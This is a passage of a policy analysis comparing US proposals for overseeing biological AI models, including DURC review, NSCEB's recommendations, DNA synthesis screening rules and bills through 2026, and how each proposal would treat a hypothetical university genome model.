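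This argument comes from experience with DURC and enhanced pathogens. The government had already written guidance for publishing such research, with help from the National Academies and the NSABB. A reviewer who first sees a finished paper can ask for a method or result to be removed, but can't undo the experiment or erase what the researchers learned. Review before the work starts can change its design, add security or prevent it. Hopkins and colleagues therefore wanted the federal government to review potentially harmful algorithms before anyone funds or begins the work. They also wanted a procedure for stopping the open release of outputs that create new pandemic risks, in case a project escaped this review.

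The proposal in the joint reply keeps DURC's timing but assigns monitoring and review to the federal government. It doesn't mention the university committee that assesses a project first under the DURC rules. In that respect, it is closer to the 2017 framework for enhanced pathogens, which relied on a federal group.

A federal reviewer could see proposals from many universities and would have better access to classified information. It would be harder for the reviewer to learn about work that involves no grant application. Reviewing a company's self-funded model before training begins would require a new legal duty to report it, and the reply doesn't specify one. Guidance for journals could affect authors with no federal funding but would miss anyone who posts a model online without submitting to a journal.

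The staff's option also concerned only computer code, so it could leave a developer free to release a model's weights, which is often the more dangerous step.

The Johns Hopkins researchers did not settle on a federal reviewer. Their December 2024 and 2026 proposals both gave an institutional board a role in early review. They have been much more consistent about when review should happen than about who should do it.

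### What the final report kept

In April 2025 the commission asked the government to spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years. Most of its recommendations deal with investment, regulation, defense, the workforce and China. None is specifically about testing AI models or deciding who may use them.

The commission addresses misuse in recommendation 4.4a, one of its top priorities, which asks Congress to direct the executive branch to "advance safe, secure, and responsible" research. It considers current oversight slow and fragmented. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening DNA orders and 10 to modernize its rules on dual-use research of concern. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different timetables. Like the Johns Hopkins researchers, the commission finds that lists of dangerous organisms work poorly for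 new or little-understood risks.

One solution the commission suggests is a new body in the Commerce Department. The body would look for emerging risks, run a no-fault reporting system and a channel for whistleblowers, and fund research on safety tools. It would modernize the select agent rules, enforce DNA screening and set up a licensing system for high-containment laboratories. Over time it would take charge of other biosafety and biosecurity policies. The commission's diagram of the work it wants to consolidate includes the 2024 DURC policy and Biden's executive order on AI, which was no longer in force.

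Research institutions would have a stronger federal overseer, which could also help them by funding methods for biosafety officers to handle projects that don't fit existing policies, such as training an AI model without handling any pathogen. The new body would also test "advanced tools" in the laboratory and help other agencies adapt policies that involve biological algorithms and data. These duties are broad enough to include AI models, but they don't require the body to examine any model or developers to submit one.

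The commission chose Commerce partly because the department has experience with technical standards and a culture of promoting innovation. That might make the body more useful to researchers than a conventional regulator would be, but it could also make the body reluctant to restrict an industry that Commerce is trying to expand.

| Idea from 2024 | Who proposed it | What the final report recommends |
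|---|---|---|
| Independent group to assess AI models | Staff | A broader safety body at Commerce, with no specific duty to assess models |
| Publication standards for harmful algorithms | Staff | Nothing specific |
| Annual intelligence assessment | Staff | Regular briefings to Congress on what agencies need to analyze biotechnology threats |
| Comparison with rival countries | Staff | An Office of Global Competition Analysis |
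| Central office for biological data | Staff | A "Web of Biological Data" run by the Energy Department |
| Cloud labs | Staff | A network set up by the National Science Foundation |
| Computing cluster and research program | Staff | Access to supercomputers through new centers at national laboratories |
| Consortium on AI and biotechnology | Staff | Nothing specific |
| Working group with intelligence allies | Staff | General work on international norms and standards |
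| Defense sandbox | Staff | No defense program, though the Commerce body could use a sandbox to test safety tools |
| Mandatory evaluations of AI models | Four groups | Nothing specific |
| Managed access to design tools | Four groups | Nothing specific |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Four groups | Enforcement by the Commerce body |
| More training and visas | Four groups | Workforce programs and new green cards |

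The commission kept most of the innovation measures, but its advice on overseeing AI models was much less specific than the earlier proposals. It omitted publication standards, although a White House memorandum had taken up the idea in October 2024. It also recommended cloud labs without the conditions that the four groups had attached. The recommendation describes a planning phase, then grants for at least two new labs and later for three more, but doesn't mention verifying samples or customers.

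The Web of Biological Data would give researchers a single point of entry to data that are now scattered across agencies and laboratories. It would have access controls from the start, with stricter controls for more sensitive data. The commission also wants "special consideration" for functional data, the kind that the Biosecurity Data Levels later placed under the strictest controls.

Yet the commission was mainly worried about other dangers. It defines sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or group, and its examples of sensitive data from nonhuman organisms are commercial, such as farm yields. By that definition, measurements of how mutations help a virus evade immunity would not be sensitive. The commission also wants large federally funded datasets to be available through an API within a year of collection. This doesn't rule out the controls the four groups wanted,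 because an API can restrict users and agencies could grant exemptions, but someone would still have to decide which pathogen data need those controls.

Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) supported the report and its recommendations two days after the report came out. Another of the four groups, the Scowcroft Institute, may have influenced the proposal for the new Commerce body. The commission's references include a paper from Texas A&M's Bush School, where the institute is based, on an independent "bioresponsibility" authority.

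### What Congress has enacted

Some of the commission's advice became law before the final report. NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) lists several successes, and the defense act for fiscal 2025 required the intelligence agencies to write a strategy on how foreign adversaries use biotechnology. That strategy is quite different from the staff's public annual assessment of AI risks.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) traces the military biotechnology provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act to the commission's final report. One of them orders the creation of a Biotechnology Management Office in the Defense Department. The act also contains the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts the use of equipment and services from "biotechnology companies of concern" in work on federal contracts and grants. The commission had recommended a similar ban on certain Chinese suppliers. An earlier bill named five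 companies. Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) explains that the law instead sets out two ways to designate companies, one of which starts from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

By NSCEB's own count, 26 provisions reflecting its recommendations, some only in part, had become law by June 2026. The measures it has publicized mostly concern defense, supply chains and research capacity. The BIOSECURE Act restricts whose equipment federal contractors may use and does not regulate the use of biological AI models.

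Several of the commission's larger proposals were still bills in 2026. Members of both chambers introduced the Web of Biological Data Act in June 2026. That month, the House and Senate armed services committees also added biotechnology provisions to their drafts of the next defense act, including research prizes and a review of military specifications that may disadvantage biotechnology products. A 2025 bill would create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, the first recommendation in the commission's final report. In September 2026, Young was still arguing for a White House biotechnology leader who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). By statute, the commission was due to dissolve in October 2026.

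## How far do the groups agree on screening DNA orders, and was it adopted?

In 2024, the four biosecurity groups asked the commission to add three controls, but its final report kept only compulsory screening of DNA orders. Helena and NTI had recommended screening in 2023, and leading AI companies, DNA manufacturers and members of both parties in Congress later supported it. It has gone further in US policy than any other idea in this debate, although the rule that the White House issued in November 2026 still applies only to researchers with federal funding.

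A virus or toxin designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone turns the design into physical material, which laboratories often do by ordering synthetic DNA from a company. The company checks the order, so the check applies regardless of which model produced the design, whether that model's weights are open, whether someone removed its safeguards, or whether the customer used AI at all. Helena called the boundary between digital designs and physical material "increasingly fragile" but also "the primary safeguard against misuse".

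### How screening works

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the screening of DNA orders to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that people could misuse the technology. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for checking both orders and customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

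When a company receives a DNA order, software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. A close match is called a "sequence of concern". Vaccine developers and many other scientists need such material, so a match doesn't prove bad intent. The company therefore verifies the customer's identity and institution and considers whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If doubts remain, the company can refuse the order and report it to the authorities. It also keeps records of orders, which may help investigators later even if the software missed something.

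HHS guidance extends these checks along the supply chain. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, says that resellers and customers who pass on a sequence of concern should also verify the recipient and record the transfer. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no DNA company sees the order. The guidance therefore recommends that the machines' manufacturers verify buyers and make sure that sequences of concern are identified before synthesis.

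### What each group asked for

All four organizations wanted government to go beyond voluntary screening. They differed mainly on how far to extend screening beyond companies that sell DNA by mail.

| | Should screening be compulsory? | What else should the checks cover? | How should detection improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helena | Yes, through government policy | Individuals who use benchtop synthesizers and assemblers | Regular attempts to defeat the screening, and new tools |
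| NTI | Yes, by law | Customers of cloud laboratories, contract research organizations and other suppliers | Screening by a sequence's predicted function |
| Johns Hopkins Center | Yes | Customers, samples and experiments at cloud laboratories | Benchmarks from NIST, in a 2026 paper by one of its researchers |
| NSCEB | Yes, with enforcement by a new Commerce Department body | No stated checks on customers of its proposed cloud laboratories | Research on safety tools in general |

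Helena described mandatory screening as only a first step. Its proposed working groups would then look for ways to cover people outside both industry and publicly funded research, because they could avoid DNA companies by making DNA on benchtop machines.

Carter and colleagues were more concerned with services, because a customer who lacks laboratory skills might pay someone else to do the work. They wanted cloud laboratories, university core facilities (shared laboratories that work for many research groups), contract research organizations and companies that sell laboratory robots to check their customers. The joint reply to the commission also expressed concern about cloud laboratories.

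This part of the agenda has made less progress. The Congressional Research Service lists three bills, two of them companion versions of the same act, that would direct the National Science Foundation to set up a network of cloud laboratories. Its description of the bills mentions no duty to check customers. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder, announced a program in November 2026 that will initially cover contract research organizations, automated laboratories, and physical materials such as live pathogens. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) presents the program as a complement to DNA screening.

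### From the 2023 order to the 2024 framework

A government can require DNA sellers to screen orders, or it can require buyers to use sellers that do. Requiring sellers to screen takes a law. Successive administrations have chosen to put the requirement on buyers, which the White House can do without Congress because agencies can attach conditions to their grants.

*For Customers*, a guide for DNA buyers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains how a clause on synthetic DNA in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to a federal screening framework. OSTP released the framework on April 29, 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the order and the framework, funding agencies would require anyone spending federal life-sciences money on synthetic DNA or RNA, or on a benchtop synthesizer, to buy from a supplier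 that followed the framework.

According to a summary Rutgers University wrote for its researchers, suppliers had to publish a statement that they followed the policy, screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least three years and protect their information systems. Screening would at first cover sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA or RNA, and the threshold would fall to 50 in October 2026.

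The framework also moved partway toward NTI's idea of screening by function. From October 2026, its definition of a sequence of concern would have included sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they didn't come from a regulated organism. The definition would have relied on established knowledge about a sequence, while NTI also wanted software to predict the function of new designs.

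The weak point was that suppliers issued their own statements of compliance. The buyer's main task was to check that the supplier complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, and the Center kept a list of suppliers that had made the statement. A university could follow the rule exactly and still buy from a company whose screening worked badly.

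### The gap and the 2026 policy

The framework remained in place after Biden's AI order ended in January 2025, and its requirements took effect on April 26. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it. The new version was to take a "commonsense approach" and encourage suppliers to adopt comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening.

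The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported screening. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the plan highlighted screening as a critical safeguard. The plan called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. It also proposed that suppliers share information about potentially malicious customers.

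The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025 without a new policy. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the government had replaced the framework. The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes it as a workable system for federally funded science.

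| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy from approved suppliers | Buyers using federal life-sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-sciences funding |
| How a supplier qualifies | It publishes its own statement of compliance | It submits orders to a screener that NIST has verified, and meets the other conditions for an "Adherent Supplier" |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
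| Minimum time for keeping records | Three years | Eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |

The most important change is outside verification. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and red-team screeners and suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explainer from a company that trains research staff, adds that HHS will coordinate with the Department of Agriculture to publish the list of approved suppliers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

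The policy penalizes the buyer. According to NTI, violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA, even though the screener now makes the technical judgement about each sequence.

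In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, 王 (2026) relays a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the new US policy on synthetic DNA will add greatly to the workload of campus biosafety officers. Esvelt nevertheless thought it would make synthetic DNA harder to misuse. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

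The federal government has adopted the idea but has not yet fully put it into practice. The requirements will take effect in stages until October 2027, and a later administration could change them. NTI's main objection is that they do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The policy calls for agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provides no means of doing so.

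Some of that wider effect may come from the market, because a supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers gains little from paying for screening. The policy doesn't reach some of those customers, and neither does DURC review.

### The open letter and the bills

Only Congress can close that gap nationally. Supporters of a law made their most visible appeal on June 3, 2026, in a letter carried in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). They asked legislators to require screening for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them, and to require records.

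The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organize *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. NSCEB counted 69 signatories in its June newsletter. NTI's chief executive, Christine Wormuth, signed and described screening as a practical response to AI systems that can teach laboratory skills to many more people.

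The Congressional Research Service points out that the rule the AI companies asked for in the letter would put the responsibilities on DNA companies, not on AI models or biological design tools. That gives AI developers an obvious interest in the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. At least one signatory's company also wanted rules on models. In the same month as the letter, Anthropic proposed that developers of the most advanced models should have to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency.

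DNA companies that screen carefully have their own reason to want a law, because they have to compete with companies that don't. NTI reports that major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. But rules that suit large companies can shut out small ones, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) answers part of this concern by pointing to free, open-source screening tools, including the IBBIS Common Mechanism and SecureDNA. Small companies would still have to pay staff to verify customers and investigate flagged orders.

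Three bills deal directly with screening:

- The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. According to AEI, it would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests, and would also order a review of the government's biosecurity powers.
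- H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, followed on August 31. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), H.R. 3029, is more modest. It would support research on measurement and technical standards but would not make anyone screen.

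The House took up H.R. 3029 in the week of July 20, 2026, and according to BillTrack50, the bill reached a Senate committee on July 21. It would authorize $5 million a year for NIST from fiscal 2027 to 2031. The money might ease the shortage Endy described, but Congress would still have to appropriate it.

The two broader bills were still pending in mid-November. NTI asked their sponsors to combine them into one bill and aim to pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. NTI wanted the rules to cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, including their sales to foreign customers. It also wanted binding regulations within a year of enactment and a review every two years.

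California has considered acting on its own through Assembly Bill 1864. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist by one of the open letter's signatories, praises the effort but argues that people could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. Buyers could similarly get around a national rule by ordering from foreign suppliers that don't screen. Hopkins thinks access to the US market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty, and notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. That incentive has little effect on companies that don't want American customers.

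### Can screening keep up with AI?

The main technical limit of screening is that AI can design dangerous sequences that differ from known ones, so software that looks for similarity may miss them. Supporters of screening have known this from the start, and in 2023 Carter and colleagues proposed that developers use AI to judge what a sequence is likely to do, regardless of what it resembles.

However, function is hard to predict, as Feldman and colleagues argued about filters inside design tools. A cautious screener might flag many harmless designs, and each flag would take up staff time and delay someone's research. Screening by function will probably work better alongside sequence comparison than in place of it.

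NIST already works with companies and researchers on better screening standards and on the risks from AI design tools. The 2026 policy also lets it update the list and algorithm centrally and test whether screeners detect the sequences they should. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to include AI-designed sequences in those tests. Private funders are paying for new screening algorithms and work on benchtop machines, but Monrad and colleagues found nobody working full-time on securing those machines.

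Low coverage may be as serious a problem as poor detection, because a better algorithm makes no difference at a supplier that doesn't screen at all. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published with Sentinel Bio in June 2026, concludes that two decades of voluntary measures failed to make screening widespread or reliable enough. Its goals for 2030 are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

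Customer checks and records are less vulnerable to advances in AI because they don't depend on recognizing the sequence. But if companies verify customers closely only after the software flags an order, a customer whose dangerous sequence it misses will also get a weaker check. Verifying every customer closely would avoid this, but it would cost more and burden the many scientists who order nothing dangerous.

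### Why screening doesn't settle how to oversee models

People can support DNA screening for opposite reasons. Those who want biological models to stay open can argue that a strong check on physical material makes restrictions on software unnecessary, while those who want managed access can support screening because no control on models will be complete. Both could sign the June letter, so a signature is little evidence of whether the signer thinks developers should have to test a model or withhold its weights.

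Carter and colleagues held the second view, and most of their report was about safeguards on models. The joint reply to the commission likewise paired mandatory screening with mandatory model evaluations.

Synthetic DNA isn't always needed, which weakens the case for relying on screening alone. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. The policy also applies to new benchtop machines, but many older ones are already in laboratories, and manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy them back. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any pandemic, natural or not.

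A more capable design tool can make sequence comparison less reliable, so the decision to release one openly also affects how well DNA companies can screen orders. Monrad and colleagues, whose organization has made screening a priority, accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then move their effort elsewhere.

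## How would each proposal treat the same model?

DNA companies can screen an order regardless of which model produced the design, but the proposals for overseeing models would treat the same model quite differently. In a hypothetical case, a university group with federal funding plans to train a genome model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, including sequences from animal viruses, and publish the weights. It does not claim that the model will have dangerous abilities, and nobody in the group will handle a virus. By the standard formula, training would take about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, or 42 percent of the 10^23 threshold that Biden's 2023 order set for biological models.

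### Would anyone review the plan?

Under the United States Government's (2014) institutional policy, the group could start work without telling anyone. The project counts as life-sciences research and might meet the definition of dual use research of concern, but the institutional review entity reviews only research that involves a listed agent.

The training data could include genomes of animal viruses on the list, such as those that cause avian flu, foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest. But OSTP excluded in silico work from the policy, so a file of sequences almost certainly isn't covered.

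The university could choose to review the project anyway, but the policy's federal oversight still wouldn't apply. The IRE might ask the group to leave out the viral sequences, for example, and no agency would have to approve that plan. If the group later tested one of the model's designs in live avian flu virus, it would have to notify the IRE. A mitigation plan for the experiment could limit how the group communicates its results, but the policy doesn't specify whether the plan could also cover the model's weights.

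In the four-group reply to the commission, Hopkins and colleagues wanted the federal government to review "potentially harmful algorithms" before anyone funds or starts the work. The animal-virus data would probably be enough to bring this project to a reviewer's attention. The reviewer would then have to decide how closely to examine it. If the reply's test for rigorous assessment also applied to this decision, the reviewer would have to guess whether the model would make it easier to build or enhance a pandemic pathogen. The reply doesn't name the agency that would do this review.

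In its December 2024 proposal, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the early decision to an IRE and the funding agency, which could refuse to approve the model. They would review the project only if it met one of the Center's three triggers. The model falls below the computing threshold, and the group developing it has claimed no capability of concern, so review would depend on whether the training data are "highly sensitive".

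The Center's definition of such data has two requirements. The data must concern a pathogen that has pandemic potential or that someone could modify to have it. They must also provide information about function, for example by showing how a virus evades immunity or by linking its genome to its host range. Data on some animal viruses would meet the first requirement, but plain sequences probably wouldn't meet the second.

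However, sequence records often name the animal that the sample came from. If the group also trained the model on those labels, the data would arguably link each genome to a host, and the project would need committee review. The Center doesn't discuss this example, but its definition seems to allow that reading. A promise in the grant application to predict which animal viruses might infect people could also trigger review, because it would probably count as claiming a capability of concern. The Center accepts that its definition of sensitive data may be too narrow, since a model might acquire a dangerous ability from data that the definition leaves out.

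Helena wanted risk-benefit assessments of research that could cause large-scale harm but did not settle who would do them. The group's federal funder seems a likely choice, because Helena also wanted funders to include the cost of safety measures in their grants. Without a definition of "large-scale harm", funders might disagree about whether to assess the model.

Carter and colleagues did not recommend reviewing a model before it is built. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* later asked public and private funders to consider biosafety and biosecurity when deciding what to fund. A funder that followed this advice could decline to fund the model or attach conditions to the grant.

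### Could the group publish the weights?

The 2014 policy would not stop the group. Under the staff options that NSCEB published in January 2024, an independent body overseen by NIST might assess the finished model. The staff did not specify when the assessment would happen, whether the university would have to cooperate, or what would follow a bad result. Their guidance on publishing code might not cover the model's weights.

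Carter and colleagues wanted developers to evaluate AI models before release, so the university group would test its own model, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. NTI had not yet decided which design tools to restrict, so it is less clear what the group should do with the results. Under NTI's more definite January 2026 framework, a broad genome model with no experimental validation would probably be at level 2, so the group could give the weights only to identifiable, legitimate users. The viral data or the wide range of organisms might raise the rating.

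The joint reply would require evaluation and red-teaming of models with "significant dual-use risks", and a federal agency would audit the results. If the tests found a pandemic-level risk, the group might have to remove some of the training data, try to make the model "unlearn" that data, or keep dangerous outputs from the public. But Hopkins and colleagues did not know whether any agency had the authority to audit a model or to act if it proved dangerous, and they wanted the auditing agency to tell Congress what new powers it needed. Applying this part of the reply to the group's model in April 2024 might therefore have required a new law.

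The Johns Hopkins Center's treatment of the model is the hardest to work out because three of its recommendations cover different sets of models. It wanted its test on viral proteins run on all genomic foundation models, so the group would have to run it even if none of the three triggers applied. Other scrutiny would depend on the triggers. The Center also recommended against openly publishing the weights of any model that has a capability of concern or that someone could "readily" modify to have one.

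The group's model could avoid all three triggers and still fall under the recommendation on weights, because other scientists could train it further on viral data, as they did with Evo. Yet the Center expected the restriction to leave out the vast majority of biological models, which suggests that "readily" has a narrow meaning. The Center doesn't specify how much further training would be too much, so the group and a cautious official could reasonably disagree about whether the group may publish the weights.

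Helena leaves the decision about release to its task forces, which would consider "whether and how" to control access to powerful models. It doesn't define "powerful", so the group wouldn't know whether it could release the model until the task forces had decided.

| Proposal | Who decides | Stage | Trigger | Reach beyond federal funding | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 DURC policy (United States Government) | IRE, then funding agency | Before the research, then at least yearly | A listed agent and a listed effect | Other work with listed agents at institutions that have federal life-sciences money | Condition of funding, since replaced |
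| Helena, 2023 | Not settled; task forces, working groups and funders have roles | Research review and access to models | Potential for large-scale harm; "powerful" models | Yes | None; suggests possible regulation |
| NTI, 2023 (Carter and colleagues) | Developer | Before release | No threshold | Yes | None; governments could add rules and incentives |
| NSCEB staff options, January 2024 | Independent group under NIST | Not stated; publication for code | Not stated | Not stated | None; ideas under consideration |
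| Joint reply, April 2024 (Hopkins and colleagues) | Federal reviewers; later the developer, with an agency's audit | Before funding or work starts, and before deployment | Potential harm, above all pandemic risks | Yes, for evaluations; unclear for early review | None; asks for mandatory rules |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, December 2024 | IRE and funder; later AISI or outside evaluators | Before development and before deployment | Claimed capability, sensitive data or more than 10^23 operations | Yes, perhaps through private funders | None; suggests regulation or funders' conditions |

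### Changing one fact at a time

The 2014 policy would still require nothing if a company built the same model with its own money. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a company can count as an institution under the policy, but even one with federal life-sciences funding would have to review only its work with listed agents.

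The early reviews in the two proposals involving Johns Hopkins would be harder to carry out if a company paid for the model from its own revenue. The Center suggested that private funders could require review by an IRE, but this company would have no outside funder. The federal reviewers in the joint reply would have no grant application to examine. The joint reply's mandatory evaluations would still apply, though the Center expected some companies to worry about their intellectual property when outsiders test their models.

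NTI's answer would stay the same and, as far as the text shows, so would the NSCEB staff's. Helena's task forces could still act, but the company would avoid review by a public funder. In practice, the company might never publish the weights, since companies often keep their best models private for competitive reasons, as Carter and colleagues noted.

Only the Johns Hopkins Center's proposal would clearly treat a larger model differently. A model 50 times larger, with 350 billion parameters, would need about 2.1 × 10^24 operations to train on the same data. That is 21 times the threshold, so the Center would want someone to assess the model's risks. Trained on the same data, even a model with 17 billion parameters would be just over the threshold. Helena's task forces might be more likely to call the 350-billion-parameter model "powerful", and the four groups to call it "highly capable",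 but neither text gives a number.

The larger model would have been trained on the same viruses. The Center would treat it differently only because of the computing power used, not because anyone had found a new danger in it. More computing power may justify testing the larger model first, but it is weak grounds for leaving the smaller one untested.

If the group instead kept the original model on its own servers and offered access only through an interface, this would make the most difference under NTI's 2026 framework, because anyone may use a level 2 tool this way. It would also satisfy the Johns Hopkins Center's recommendation on weights. The group could tighten the safeguards later if another technology made the model more dangerous, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights.

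The Center would still want the model evaluated. It wanted developers of closed models to meet similar standards, because users can find ways around safeguards and developers often close a model for commercial reasons. The joint reply's evaluations and the NSCEB staff's independent assessments would presumably apply as before. The staff's guidance on publishing code would matter less if the group published no code. Under Helena's proposal, the task forces would still have to decide whether to require checks on who was using the model, though an interface would make such checks practical.

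More of the answers would change if the model were a general-purpose LLM of the same size. NTI's answer would be firmer, because Carter and colleagues already considered access controls ready to apply to LLMs in 2023. Helena wanted guardrails for both kinds of model. The NSCEB staff wanted assessments adapted to the type of model, but their heading was "AI models for biotechnology", and it is unclear whether that covers a general chatbot.

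The joint reply supported red-teaming of frontier LLMs. A 7-billion-parameter model would be small for an LLM, so the four groups might not consider it capable enough for mandatory tests. An early federal review would also be less useful, because a general-purpose LLM has no stated biological purpose to examine. The 2014 policy would be even less relevant than to the genome model.

The Johns Hopkins Center wrote its December 2024 proposal for biological models, so the LLM would mostly fall outside it. The computing used to train the LLM would also be about 2,400 times below the general threshold in Biden's order. The test on viral proteins would no longer suit the model either. However, the Center wanted evaluators to examine how well LLMs help people use biological tools, and cited a Microsoft study in which GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions for Rosetta, a protein design program. For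 a small LLM, which design tool it can help a novice operate might therefore matter more than what it knows about viruses.

### Which approach does each proposal take?

Under the 2014 policy, the institution conducts the review and the federal government approves the plan, but the review does not cover the model. NTI's 2023 report relies mainly on managed access. It also calls for evaluation, which developers would do first and governments would later help to spread. The NSCEB staff options would move model assessment to a government-supervised group.

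The joint reply combines government evaluation with managed access but relies more on government evaluation. Federal reviewers would review the project first, and an agency would audit the developer's tests. For managed access, the four groups asked only for an assessment of how to apply it to the riskiest design tools. The Johns Hopkins Center's December 2024 proposal combines all three approaches: an IRE before development, tests before deployment and managed access afterwards. Helena's statement also combines approaches, but more loosely, because it lets its task forces and working groups choose among the methods.

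These labels describe documents better than organizations. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center both signed the joint reply, so each has taken two positions on a model like this one. NTI's own report would let the university group test its model voluntarily, while the reply would require testing if the risk were significant. The Center named one early reviewer in the reply and another in its own December proposal. Neither organization explained the difference, which may reflect the audience, since Congress can create new federal powers, whereas AISI could only offer guidance.

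## Which ideas entered US policy in 2023 and 2024?

Between October 2023 and October 2024, the Biden administration issued four documents that dealt with biological AI models: an executive order on AI, a new policy on dual-use research, a request for comment from AISI and a national security memorandum. Each contains ideas that at least one of the four organizations also proposed. This doesn't prove that the organizations influenced the documents, because officials and biosecurity experts draw on the same research and often meet. OSTP itself had asked in September 2023 whether to add in silico research to its oversight policies.

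### A test of influence

The weakest evidence that a proposal shaped a policy is that the proposal came out first. Shared wording or details are stronger evidence if they are unusual enough that two authors would be unlikely to choose them separately. The strongest evidence is acknowledgment by an official or an official document that the proposal was a source. An organization's own claim to influence doesn't count as such acknowledgment, but it can show where to look.

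OSTP's 2024 DURC policy evidently took its definition of "reasonably anticipated" from OSTP's own September 2023 notice. According to the news report *White House seeks input on tightening* (2023), the notice suggested a definition that excluded results that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The final definition uses the same phrase and most of the rest of the suggested wording.

### Helena's claim

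Helena says its statement and the related discussions "have influenced U.S. executive orders on AI", as well as Senate testimony and reports released in response to the UK's AI Safety Summit. It also says it has been asked to brief policymakers, including senior members of the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. It doesn't name the orders or provisions, and it doesn't date the briefings.

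Helena published its statement in July 2023, before President Biden signed the AI order on October 30. The order also covers two of the statement's main subjects, DNA screening and the testing of AI models for biological risks. But the two documents differ in the details that might show a direct link.

Helena wanted public-private task forces on AI at the highest level of government. The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required DHS to set up an AI Safety and Security Board with members from industry, universities and government, but the board was to advise on critical infrastructure. Helena also suggested identity checks on people who use powerful models. The order called for identity checks on some foreign customers of American cloud computing companies, but the stated purpose was to stop cyberattacks.

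The order's provisions on biological risk don't name any outside organization as the source of an idea. Helena's claim is plausible, especially as the order assigned DHS one of the main studies of biological misuse, but the text shows only that Helena's ideas came first. A dated record of the briefings, or an account from an official who helped draft the order, would be better evidence.

The evidence that the other three organizations influenced this order is weaker. NTI published its main report in the same month, so officials are unlikely to have relied on the published version, though they may have heard its ideas earlier. NSCEB's staff wrote their policy options three months after the order and cited it as the model for one of them, a pilot program to give researchers computing power and data.

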